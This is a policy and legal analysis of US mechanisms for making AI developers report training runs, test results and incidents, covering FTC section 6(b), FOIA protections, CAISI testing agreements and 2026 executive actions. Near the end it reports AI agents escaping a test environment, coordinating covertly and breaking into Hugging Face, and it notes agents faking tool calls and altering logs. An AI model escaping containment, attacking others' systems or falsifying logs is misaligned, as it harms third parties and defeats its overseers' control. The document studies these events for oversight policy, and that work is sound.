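In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered about 100 named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers fully automated systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

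NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order under an existing vehicle safety law, 49 U.S.C. 30166, so it did not need a new rule. The law lets the agency order manufacturers to file reports or answer specific questions. The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. A revision that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver assistance. Companies file other reports monthly, and NHTSA publishes the data. The law sets penalties of up to $21,000 a day for each violation and $105 million for a related series of violations, before inflation adjustments.

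The agency has enforced the order against at least one company for leaving out an important fact. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports did not mention the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in 2024 and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. NHTSA could check the reports against video, and an agency that receives a developer's account of a training run would also need some independent evidence, such as a cloud provider's records.

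### Federal Trade Commission orders

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 lets the Commission order companies to file "annual or special" reports or answer written questions about their organization, business, conduct and practices. The Commission does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law, and it commonly uses the section to study an industry. If a company does not answer, the government can ask a court to order it to comply. The act also sets a penalty of $100 a day, now about $700 after inflation adjustments, for a company still in default 30 days after a formal notice.

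The Commission has used section 6(b) on AI companies at least twice. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between cloud providers and developers. Its staff reported a year later that the deals committed developers to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It needed no new legislation to compel this safety information.

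The Commission's 2026 investigation of AI companies uses a different power, the civil investigative demand. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the investigation on September 30 and that it focused on risks to consumers. Two weeks later, the Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI these demands, which are subpoenas for investigating possible violations of law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

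Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to Axios reporting cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the Commission planned to seek testimony from top executives and documents from other companies. The Commission does not appear to have announced any findings. The demands could produce detailed information about a training run in which something went wrong, but they do not require either company to report its next run.

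### The five regimes compared

Penalties in the table are the amounts in the statutes, before any adjustment for inflation.

| Regime | Trigger | Content | Frequency | Maximum penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS surveys, DPA section 705 | A letter from BIS | Capacity, finances, suppliers, technology | Once per survey | $10,000 and a year in prison | Over 60 surveys by 2019, one on AI |
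| Chemical reporting, TSCA section 8 | Usually 25,000 pounds at one site in a year | Volumes, uses, known hazards | Every four years, and immediately for substantial risks | $37,500 a day, and prison for knowing and willful violations | Routine reports continue, PFAS reports repeatedly delayed |
| Chemical weapons declarations, 1998 act | Set quantities, from 100 grams to 200 metric tons | Past activity and some plans | Every year | $5,000 per missing report, and a year in prison for knowing violations | Filed since 2000 |
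| Automated-driving crashes, 49 U.S.C. 30166 | A crash within 30 seconds of the system's use | Circumstances, vehicle, injuries | Within five days or monthly | $21,000 a day, up to $105 million | Public data, action against Cruise |
| FTC orders, section 6(b) | An order from the Commission | Answers to its questions | Annual or special | $100 a day | AI studies begun in 2024 and 2025 |

The chemical weapons declarations and the routine chemical reports are the most secure of these requirements. In each case, Congress wrote the duty into a statute on that subject, companies can tell from a measured quantity whether they must file, and a single agency has handled the reporting for years. Both survive a change of president, although an administration can weaken the rules or neglect enforcement. A company also cannot easily argue that Congress never meant the agency to have the information.

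The PFAS delays show that a reporting duty written into a statute can still produce no reports for years. Congress gave EPA a deadline for writing the rule but set no date for the companies' reports. It also set no minimum quantity, so even importers of finished products had to investigate what their goods contained. The crash order shows that an agency can act quickly without a specific statutory duty if it already regulates the industry and has broad power to demand reports. No agency regulates AI developers the way NHTSA regulates carmakers.

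The history of section 6(b) supports the same conclusion as the five examples, though five examples cannot prove what makes a reporting law last. In the 1970s the Commission used section 6(b) to make about 450 of the largest manufacturers report their sales, costs and profits for each line of business every year. Many sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the program in 1978, but the Commission later abandoned it. The Commission also ran a quarterly survey of corporate finances. In the early 1980s Congress moved the survey to the Census Bureau, which still runs it, and gave it its own section of the U.S. Code.

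### Using section 6(b) for training runs

The two chemical laws do not cover software, and NHTSA could ask about a model only if it was part of a vehicle or vehicle equipment. That leaves the BIS surveys and section 6(b). BIS has to connect its questions to the national defense, while the Commission only has to connect its questions to business conduct it has authority to examine. Section 6(b) is therefore the stronger basis for asking an American developer about a model it trained in the United States for civilian use.

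The Commission could justify the reports as a study of competition. If only a few companies can afford training runs above 10^26 operations, then the number of such runs, their cost and who owns the machines are basic facts about the market. The Commission asked about computing resources in its 2024 study for much the same reason. For consumer protection, it could ask whether developers' public safety claims match their test results. The 1978 ruling supports yearly reports, and the word "annual" in the statute makes it hard to argue that Congress intended only occasional studies.

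The Commission can also avoid White House clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act by sending the same questions to fewer than ten people or companies. Its AI studies went to five and seven companies. BIS estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, so nine orders might cover most of the largest training runs, though they would miss any developer the Commission had not heard of. The FTC Act allows the Commission to issue "general" orders as well as special ones. General orders might support a duty on every company above a threshold, but that duty would need clearance and would be much more likely to end up in court.

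Section 6(b) fits badly with other parts of the 2023 reporting duty. The Commission protects consumers and competition, so it would struggle to justify questions about foreign spies stealing model weights or a model's usefulness to a weapons program. It also generally lacks jurisdiction over genuine non-profit organizations, which would exclude most university laboratories. It could ask about planned runs as part of a company's business plans, but a yearly report would often arrive after the run had ended. A fine of about $700 a day is only roughly $255,000 a year, so in practice the Commission would depend on a court order.

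Section 6(b) is probably the best power the government has now for getting a basic annual count of large training runs, but it is unclear whether the Commission wants to use it that way. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. A later chairman could also end the reports without asking Congress.

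### The Fourth Amendment and Morton Salt

These duties must all satisfy the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The leading case on compulsory business reports, *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), involved section 6(b). After a court upheld the Commission's order that salt producers stop certain pricing practices, the Commission told them to file detailed reports showing that they were complying. Two companies refused, arguing among other things that the Commission could use section 6 only for general economic studies and that it was seeking information in the hope of finding violations, without grounds to suspect any.

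Justice Jackson wrote for the Court that the Commission could demand the reports. An agency does not need evidence of a violation before it asks questions, and may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that companies are obeying the law. The Court applied the same test of authority, definiteness and relevance that a BIS subpoena would have to pass. Jackson also warned that an inquiry could go too far if it was too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject.

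A demand for the date, size and location of each run above 10^26 operations would easily pass. To be definite, it would need to settle details that BIS left open in 2024, such as whether to add up the operations from separate jobs on the same model. A demand for "all information relating to safety" would be more vulnerable, because a developer could not tell when it had complied.

Requiring companies to report on their customers raises a harder problem. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court let the Treasury require banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, a useful precedent for requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and similar companies hand over monthly data on everyone who listed a home. He thought the companies were likely to win their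 Fourth Amendment claim because the city wanted records of all hosts, whether or not it had any reason to examine them. Cloud reporting limited to training runs above 10^26 operations would be much closer to the bank case, while a duty to send the government every customer's records would resemble the New York law.

### Compelled speech

Companies can also object under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned an Ohio rule requiring lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to say that clients might still owe court costs. Under that test, the government can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. In *National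 Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the test to a notice about abortion services, so even an accurate disclosure can face much stricter review.

The most relevant recent case is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on their content rules, including how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these reports were not commercial speech because they made companies state opinions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, and found that the requirement would probably fail it. The judges suggested that California might instead have asked only whether a company moderated these categories, without requiring it to define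 them. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the reporting provisions at issue.

Weeks earlier the same court had blocked another California requirement in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). It would have made online businesses assess in writing whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still treated them as compelled opinions.

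The federal appeals court in Washington has been more willing to accept confidential reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to giving the Securities and Exchange Commission a list of its holdings. The court applied a lenient standard to that part of the reporting requirement, largely because only the agency would see the list. This reasoning favors requiring developers to report confidentially to BIS over requiring them to publish. H.R. 7688 would send challenges to DPA actions to that court.

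The number of operations in a training run, the chips used and the dates are facts about a company's own business, and a First Amendment challenge to a requirement to report them would probably fail in either court. The result of a particular red-team test is also a fact, although developers may disagree about what it means. Answering a question such as "How likely is this model to help a terrorist?" requires a prediction on a subject of intense public dispute. A California developer could compare that prediction to the assessments in *NetChoice*. The government would reply that those cases concerned companies' judgments about their users' speech, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures what a product can do.

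## How reported information is protected

A developer required to answer questions about its red-team tests still controls how much detail it gives. It can send one page stating that testers found weaknesses and engineers fixed them, or forty pages with the exact prompts that defeated the safeguards. Officials will rarely know what the shorter version leaves out. How much the developer discloses depends largely on who else it expects to read the answer.

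A competitor that learned the date and size of a developer's planned training run could guess when its next model was coming. A thief who learned how the developer guards its model weights could plan around those measures. A description of an unfixed vulnerability is close to a set of instructions for exploiting it. A cloud provider may lose customers if it reports their names.

Congress lets aviation regulators keep voluntary safety reports secret if publishing them would discourage people from filing more. The Transportation Department relied on that law 22 times in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*. AI reports have no equivalent law, but several general laws protect them. Which ones apply depends on how the report reached the government.

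### Section 705's confidentiality clause

Section 705(d) of the DPA prohibits the disclosure of information that the President deems confidential, or for which the company has requested confidential treatment, unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully violates this clause faces the same maximum fine and prison term as someone who refuses to answer. H.R. 7688 would raise the fine.

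The clause does not require the President to warn the company or hear its objections before he lifts the protection, but he can lift it only for reasons of national defense. If BIS learned from a survey that a popular model gave dangerous medical advice, it would need some connection to national defense before it could warn the public over the company's objection.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Since 1976, it has applied only if that statute leaves officials no discretion over withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of information to withhold. Section 705(d) may not meet any of these conditions.

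The main obstacle is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978). The Commerce Department had refused to release exporters' reports of requests to join foreign boycotts, citing a clause worded almost exactly like section 705(d), except that its test was the "national interest". The court held that the clause did not meet Exemption 3 because it covered anything the department might collect and gave officials almost no guidance on what to release.

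The government could argue that "national defense" is a more precise test, because the *Kreps* court mentioned with approval a nuclear law that allows publication only "without undue risk to the common defense and security". A court that followed *Kreps* would probably reject this argument. In the nuclear law, Congress identified a harm that publication might cause, but the only question under section 705(d) is whether secrecy causes harm.

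No court appears to have decided whether section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) omits it, as it does every statute that no court has considered. Commerce still cited section 705(d) four times in fiscal 2025. The judges in *Kreps* also declined to decide what they called the "thorny question" of whether files lose their protection when the statute behind them lapses. Commerce may have to answer that question if the DPA expires on December 11.

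A statute enacted since a 2009 amendment must cite Exemption 3 to qualify under it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's FOIA guide. A newer clause in the same chapter of the law, the U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure*, cites it and lists exceptions for legal proceedings and for Congress.

### Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act

If section 705(d) does not protect the reported information, BIS would rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. Courts used to require evidence that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on food-stamp payments to individual stores. The Court held that information is confidential if its owner customarily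 and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) notes that the Court used the words "at least", so it left open whether the assurance is essential.

A red-team report on a commercial model should pass this test, and section 705(d) provides the assurance of confidentiality. But developers often publish summaries of their test results when they release a model. A journalist could probably get the passages that match the published summary, but not the prompts or transcripts that the developer kept private. A university laboratory that sells nothing might struggle to show that its results were commercial.

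Since 2016, agencies have also had to identify a foreseeable harm before withholding most records. Courts disagree about how this requirement applies to Exemption 4. A developer might find it hard to explain the harm in releasing the size of a training run that finished three years earlier.

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. For confidential business information, that requirement usually comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without legal authorization. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), a case about the release of Chrysler's affirmative-action reports, the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue under the act but can ask a court to stop an unlawful release under the APA. A 1987 executive order generally requires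 agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has marked confidential, so that it has time to sue.

### Export files and infrastructure information

Export-control files have firmer protection. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires Commerce to withhold licence applications, required reports and investigation evidence from the public unless the Secretary determines that release is in the national interest. That exception is as vague as the one in *Kreps*, but in this statute Congress named the types of information. Courts have accepted this kind of clause since at least the 1980s, when an appeals court ruled against Lessner, who had asked Commerce for licensing records (decision on Justia).

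The protection is weaker if the Secretary wants to publish the information. Ordinary judicial review does not cover actions under ECRA, so a developer probably could not bring the kind of suit that *Chrysler* allows.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers companies stronger protection. If a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure, with a short statement claiming protection, the information is exempt from FOIA and state open-records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither the government nor a private plaintiff can use it in a civil suit without the company's consent.

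Few AI reports would qualify. Information that BIS compels under section 705 is not voluntary, and information that a developer gives to Commerce does not qualify because it was submitted to the wrong department. The information must also concern infrastructure security. A warning that a model can find flaws in power-grid software probably qualifies, but a schedule of chip purchases does not.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

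Even when the government has authority to publish a trade secret, it may have to compensate the owner. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave EPA in order to sell pesticides. In 1978 Congress let EPA publish much of this data and use it to judge competitors' products. The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

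- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law promised no confidentiality, and the Trade Secrets Act alone did not create a reasonable expectation of it. Disclosure was not a taking.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law expressly guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Disclosure, or use for a competitor's benefit, could be a taking.
- After that, Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit data in return for permission to sell. Disclosure was not a taking.

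Monsanto could not use the takings claim to stop disclosure. It had to seek compensation afterwards, and the amount would depend on how much of the secret's value the disclosure had destroyed.

Like Monsanto in the middle period, a developer that answers a section 705 demand gives the government information under a statutory promise of confidentiality. The government would argue that the national-defense exception warned the developer that its information could be disclosed. But unlike Monsanto, which chose to submit its data, the developer has to answer and gets nothing in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. The lead opinion reasoned that the state had offered the companies no special benefit in exchange for their secrets.

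If the President published the design of a developer's security system, the developer would have a decent claim for compensation. A claim over the date of a training run would be much weaker, because the date may be confidential without being a trade secret. If officials shared the security design with one allied government that kept it secret, the design would keep most of its value and there would be little to compensate.

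### One report, four routes

Suppose a developer has a 40-page red-team report on a model that it sells. The report gives test scores, a prompt that makes the model help attack industrial control software, and a plan to fix the problem. The developer has published none of it. The report could reach the Commerce Department in four ways:

- BIS demands it under section 705, and the developer requests confidential treatment.
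- The developer attaches it to an application for an export licence.
- The developer gives it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements.
- An executive emails it to a Commerce official who never asked for it.

| Route | Journalist | Congressional committee | Another federal agency | Foreign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
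| Section 705 | Probably not | Probably, after negotiation | Probably, for defense purposes | Only with the developer's consent or a national-defense finding |
| Export licence | No, unless the Secretary finds release in the national interest | Yes, on request | Yes for enforcement agencies, case by case for others | Possibly, in confidence |
| Testing agreement | Probably not | Yes | Depends on the agreement | Normally with the developer's consent |
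| Unsolicited email | Probably not, but this is the journalist's best chance | Yes | Yes | Only if some other law authorizes it |

The journalist has the best chance of obtaining the email, because nobody promised the executive privacy and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the lack of a promise matters. The executive could have avoided this uncertainty by getting a written promise first.

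Protection for the report given to CAISI depends largely on the type of agreement. The Justice Department's list of qualifying statutes includes the statute on cooperative research and development agreements, which are formal contracts between a federal laboratory and a company. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements as memorandums of understanding, which may not qualify. If they don't, the report's protection would depend on Exemption 4.

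CAISI also evaluates models itself, before and after release, according to NIST. Results its own staff produce are not information obtained from the company, so Exemption 4 would protect only the parts that reveal what the company told CAISI. A cooperative research agreement would let the government withhold its own results for up to five years.

A congressional committee can get much more of the reported information than a journalist can. Agencies cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold trade secrets from Congress, as Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) explains. Under ECRA, Commerce must give the report to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chairman or senior minority member asks. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. That restriction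 is hard to enforce, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in debate.

Section 705(d) does not mention Congress, and officials have relied on similar omissions to withhold information from it. In 1975 Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to give a House subcommittee the boycott reports later at issue in *Kreps*. In a letter held by the Ford Library, he offered to make the national-interest determination and hand them over if the subcommittee promised in writing to keep them confidential. The subcommittee got the reports on confidential terms, but only after it voted to hold him in contempt.

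ECRA requires Commerce to share information with other agencies that enforce export controls. Section 705(d) does not define "disclosed", but the term probably does not cover passing a report to the Defense Department, since BIS often conducts surveys for other departments. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the penalties for unlawful disclosure also apply to staff at the agency that receives the information. Another agency may not need Commerce's copy. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could demand the same report from the developer.

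ECRA would be the easiest route for a British or Japanese agency to get a report, because its confidentiality clause forbids only "public disclosure". Commerce would still need some legal authority for the disclosure to satisfy the Trade Secrets Act. Section 705(d) forbids disclosure of any kind, so officials would normally ask the developer for permission. In the chemical weapons law, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* has express exceptions for the treaty's international staff, Congress and enforcement. Once a foreign government has a report, its own law determines who else can read it.

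### What the law does not cover

These rules all govern what officials choose to disclose, so they do little to prevent theft. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system that chemical plants had used to file security plans and vulnerability assessments with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files, but it warned the companies that they might have. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department later proposed to collect developers' notifications by email. Section 705(d) punishes only willful violations, so an official who carelessly lost the red-team report would commit no crime under it. The developer would probably also struggle to get compensation.

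Staff who leave for a competitor are a harder problem. The Trade Secrets Act applies to people who work for the government, so it may not cover what they reveal after they leave. Section 705(d) applies to "any person", including former officials, but it forbids only publishing or disclosing the information, not using it. A former BIS analyst could advise a new employer to bring forward a model's release without explaining that a rival's large training run was about to finish. The DPA makes it a crime for officials to use confidential information to speculate on commodity exchanges, but has no similar rule about working for a competitor.

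The Congressional Research Service notes that the DPA also lets the government set up a volunteer pool of industry executives who can be called into public service. An AI executive who served this way could see competitors' answers and then go back to his company, unless conflict-of-interest rules kept him away from the files.

Officials can also use a company's answers against it. Census law allows people's answers to be used only for statistics, which is partly why the court in *Kreps* thought that law was written precisely enough. Section 705 has no such limit, and BIS both conducts surveys and enforces export controls. If a developer reported a cluster in Malaysia, BIS could investigate how the chips got there. A corporation cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. Under ECRA, individuals who claim it must still answer, but prosecutors cannot use their answers against them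 except in cases such as perjury. A developer's lawyers would know about these risks when deciding how much to report.

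## Voluntary testing agreements and state laws since 2025

Federal officials now rarely make demands that would show how much a developer is willing to disclose. After Trump revoked Biden's order, the government turned to voluntary testing agreements. California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws, but the Trump administration has been trying to undo state AI laws since December 2025.

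### The agreements with CAISI

The Commerce Department made its first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Biden's order was still in force. Its AI Safety Institute announced them in August 2024, MeriTalk reported. Each company agreed to let the institute test its major new models before and after public release and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The center continued to test models for much the same risks, mainly whether they could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements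 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and disclosed that it had renegotiated its first two agreements.

By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who asks an ordinary version for help with a pathogen may get a refusal and learn little about what information the model could provide. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

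NIST announced no minimum period of access and no penalty for a company that withholds a model. A developer that declines can still release its model. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements in May.

Declining could still hurt a company, because the same department controls exports and the government is a large customer. But cooperating did not protect Anthropic, which had an agreement with the center when the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the dispute over autonomous weapons, and when Lutnick's licensing letter forced it to switch off two models in June.

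### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump added a second route for testing with Executive Order 14409. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of how well they can hack, not on training compute. A developer could check a 10^26 compute threshold against its own records, but it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. A model that is excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking would probably fall outside the order, however large it is.

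Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which are organizations selected for early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on October 1, the NSA could get access as early as September 1. By then the developer would usually have finished the main training run.

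The 30-day period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed version, Fortune (2026) reported.

Section 3(c) of the order states that section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Lutnick sent Anthropic his licensing letter ten days after Trump signed the order. The clause also does not mention reports, so it does not affect BIS's surveys.

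The administration finished the framework by August 3 but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On September 9, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favors AI safeguards, asked Trump to release the document. The administration had still not published it the next day, CBS News reported. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies when he discussed the program in August. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which developers take part or whether any has refused.

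### The September accord and the October guidance

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes them:

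- monitoring of what a model can do during training and use, including whether it gets into computer systems it should not;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks it again; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

All of this information stays with the company and its auditor. None of the four layers requires a report to the government. The accord may still make a future reporting law easier to obey, because companies would already have the records.

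Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

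The guidance gave the government its first definition of the incidents it wants companies to report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agencies treat the trick as an instruction. The agencies also defined near-misses, and a company may report either type of event to the center and to the NSA after meeting any legal duties.

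This channel remains on the voluntary side of the distinction that NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, draws between information sharing and incident reporting. The slides describe information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. In October the agencies named recipients and defined the events to report, but they could not require anyone to file.

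### The 2024 proposal and the present arrangements

BIS's 2024 proposed rule would have given the government a different kind of information from what it gets now.

| | Proposed rule, 2024 | Federal arrangements, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides it | Every US company or person above a threshold, at most 15 by BIS's estimate | Developers that volunteer, including the five with testing agreements |
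| Training runs above 10^26 operations | Reports every quarter, with plans for the next six months | No regular report |
| Large computing clusters | Reports every quarter | No regular report on clusters in the United States |
| Who holds model weights and how they guard them | Written answers to BIS | Whatever a developer chooses to share |
| Dangerous abilities | The developer's own test results | The government's own tests, sometimes on versions without safeguards |
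| Incidents | No separate duty | Voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | None |

The government probably understands the dangerous abilities of particular models better now than it would have under the proposed rule, because its testers can ask follow-up questions, while BIS would have read whatever summary a developer sent. But it learns less than it would have about what happens before a model is ready to test. Unless a developer mentions it, no federal agency would learn that a run three times larger than any before had started in Virginia, or that a company outside the five had bought enough chips to attempt one.

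### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

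Ten members of the House later complained that OpenAI had not noticed for a week. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that their letter also described agents faking tool calls and altering log files.

Federal agencies could have read about the attack from July 16, but OpenAI did not know before July 20 that it was responsible, so it could hardly have told them earlier. The public record does not make clear when OpenAI first told an agency or how much it disclosed. OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on August 26. The earliest publicly known compulsory demand from a federal agency came in mid-October, three months after the attack became public, when the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas covering security incidents generally.

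No federal duty seems to have required OpenAI to report the attack. The existing rules on computer intrusions mostly apply to the victim:

- A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only under a final rule that CISA had postponed into 2026. Even with the rule in force, the duty would fall on Hugging Face, if it qualified as critical infrastructure at all.
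- Public companies must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents within four business days. Neither company's shares traded publicly.
- Defense contractors must report intrusions into systems that hold certain defense information. The agents broke into somebody else's systems.

The October guidance identifies the same gap. A control incident originates in a company's own system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on that system.

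The testing arrangements did not help either. Officials had not finished the June framework when OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test, and the framework concerns models that developers are about to share with outsiders.

Requiring companies to report large runs cannot substitute for requiring them to report incidents. The 2024 proposed rule would not have been much better at alerting BIS to the attack. OpenAI would have had to notify BIS of large runs and clusters on July 15, two days after the attack ended and five days before it knew its agents were responsible. If BIS had sent follow-up questions a week later, the answers would have been due on August 21. A broad question about safety might have revealed the attack then, five days before the public reports.

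### Arguments for and against voluntary access

Supporters of the agreements can point to their speed. BIS never finished its proposed rule, while CAISI signed agreements with three companies without a draft, a comment period or any risk of a lawsuit. CAISI can also change what it tests as soon as models change, and NIST says the agreements leave room to respond quickly to new developments.

Voluntary testing also encourages candor. A company that must report to BIS has reason to disclose as little as it can, while one that wants to know whether its model can write a cyberattack on a power grid has reason to let experts test it with the safeguards off. The NSA also has intelligence about real attackers that developers cannot see, and can use it in a classified test without publishing it.

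Under a mandatory regime, developers might reduce some of this cooperation to the legal minimum. That would be a drawback, but how much they cut back would depend on what the law requires. A duty to report the date and size of a training run would give a developer little reason to withdraw from testing.

The argument from candor applies mainly to information a company is content to share. A developer has much more reason to let testers confirm that its model is safe than to report that its agents attacked another company. The ten House members called self-reporting and internal evaluations insufficient. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who has introduced a bill requiring government tests, argues that private testers cannot fill the gap because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk. His objection applies less to testing by CAISSI than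 to the September accord, which relies on private auditors.

The government knows least about developers that don't sign voluntary agreements. In 2026 the best-known American developers had all signed some form of agreement, so the concern is partly about well-funded newcomers.

CAISSI, which does the testing, is in a weak position. Congress has not given it permanent legal standing. Its first director of 2026, Collin Burns, left after four days, and officials were reportedly uneasy about his past work at Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the center has had only an acting head since. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped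 publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised fears that politics would affect the results. Others thought the White House's attention might bring the center more money.

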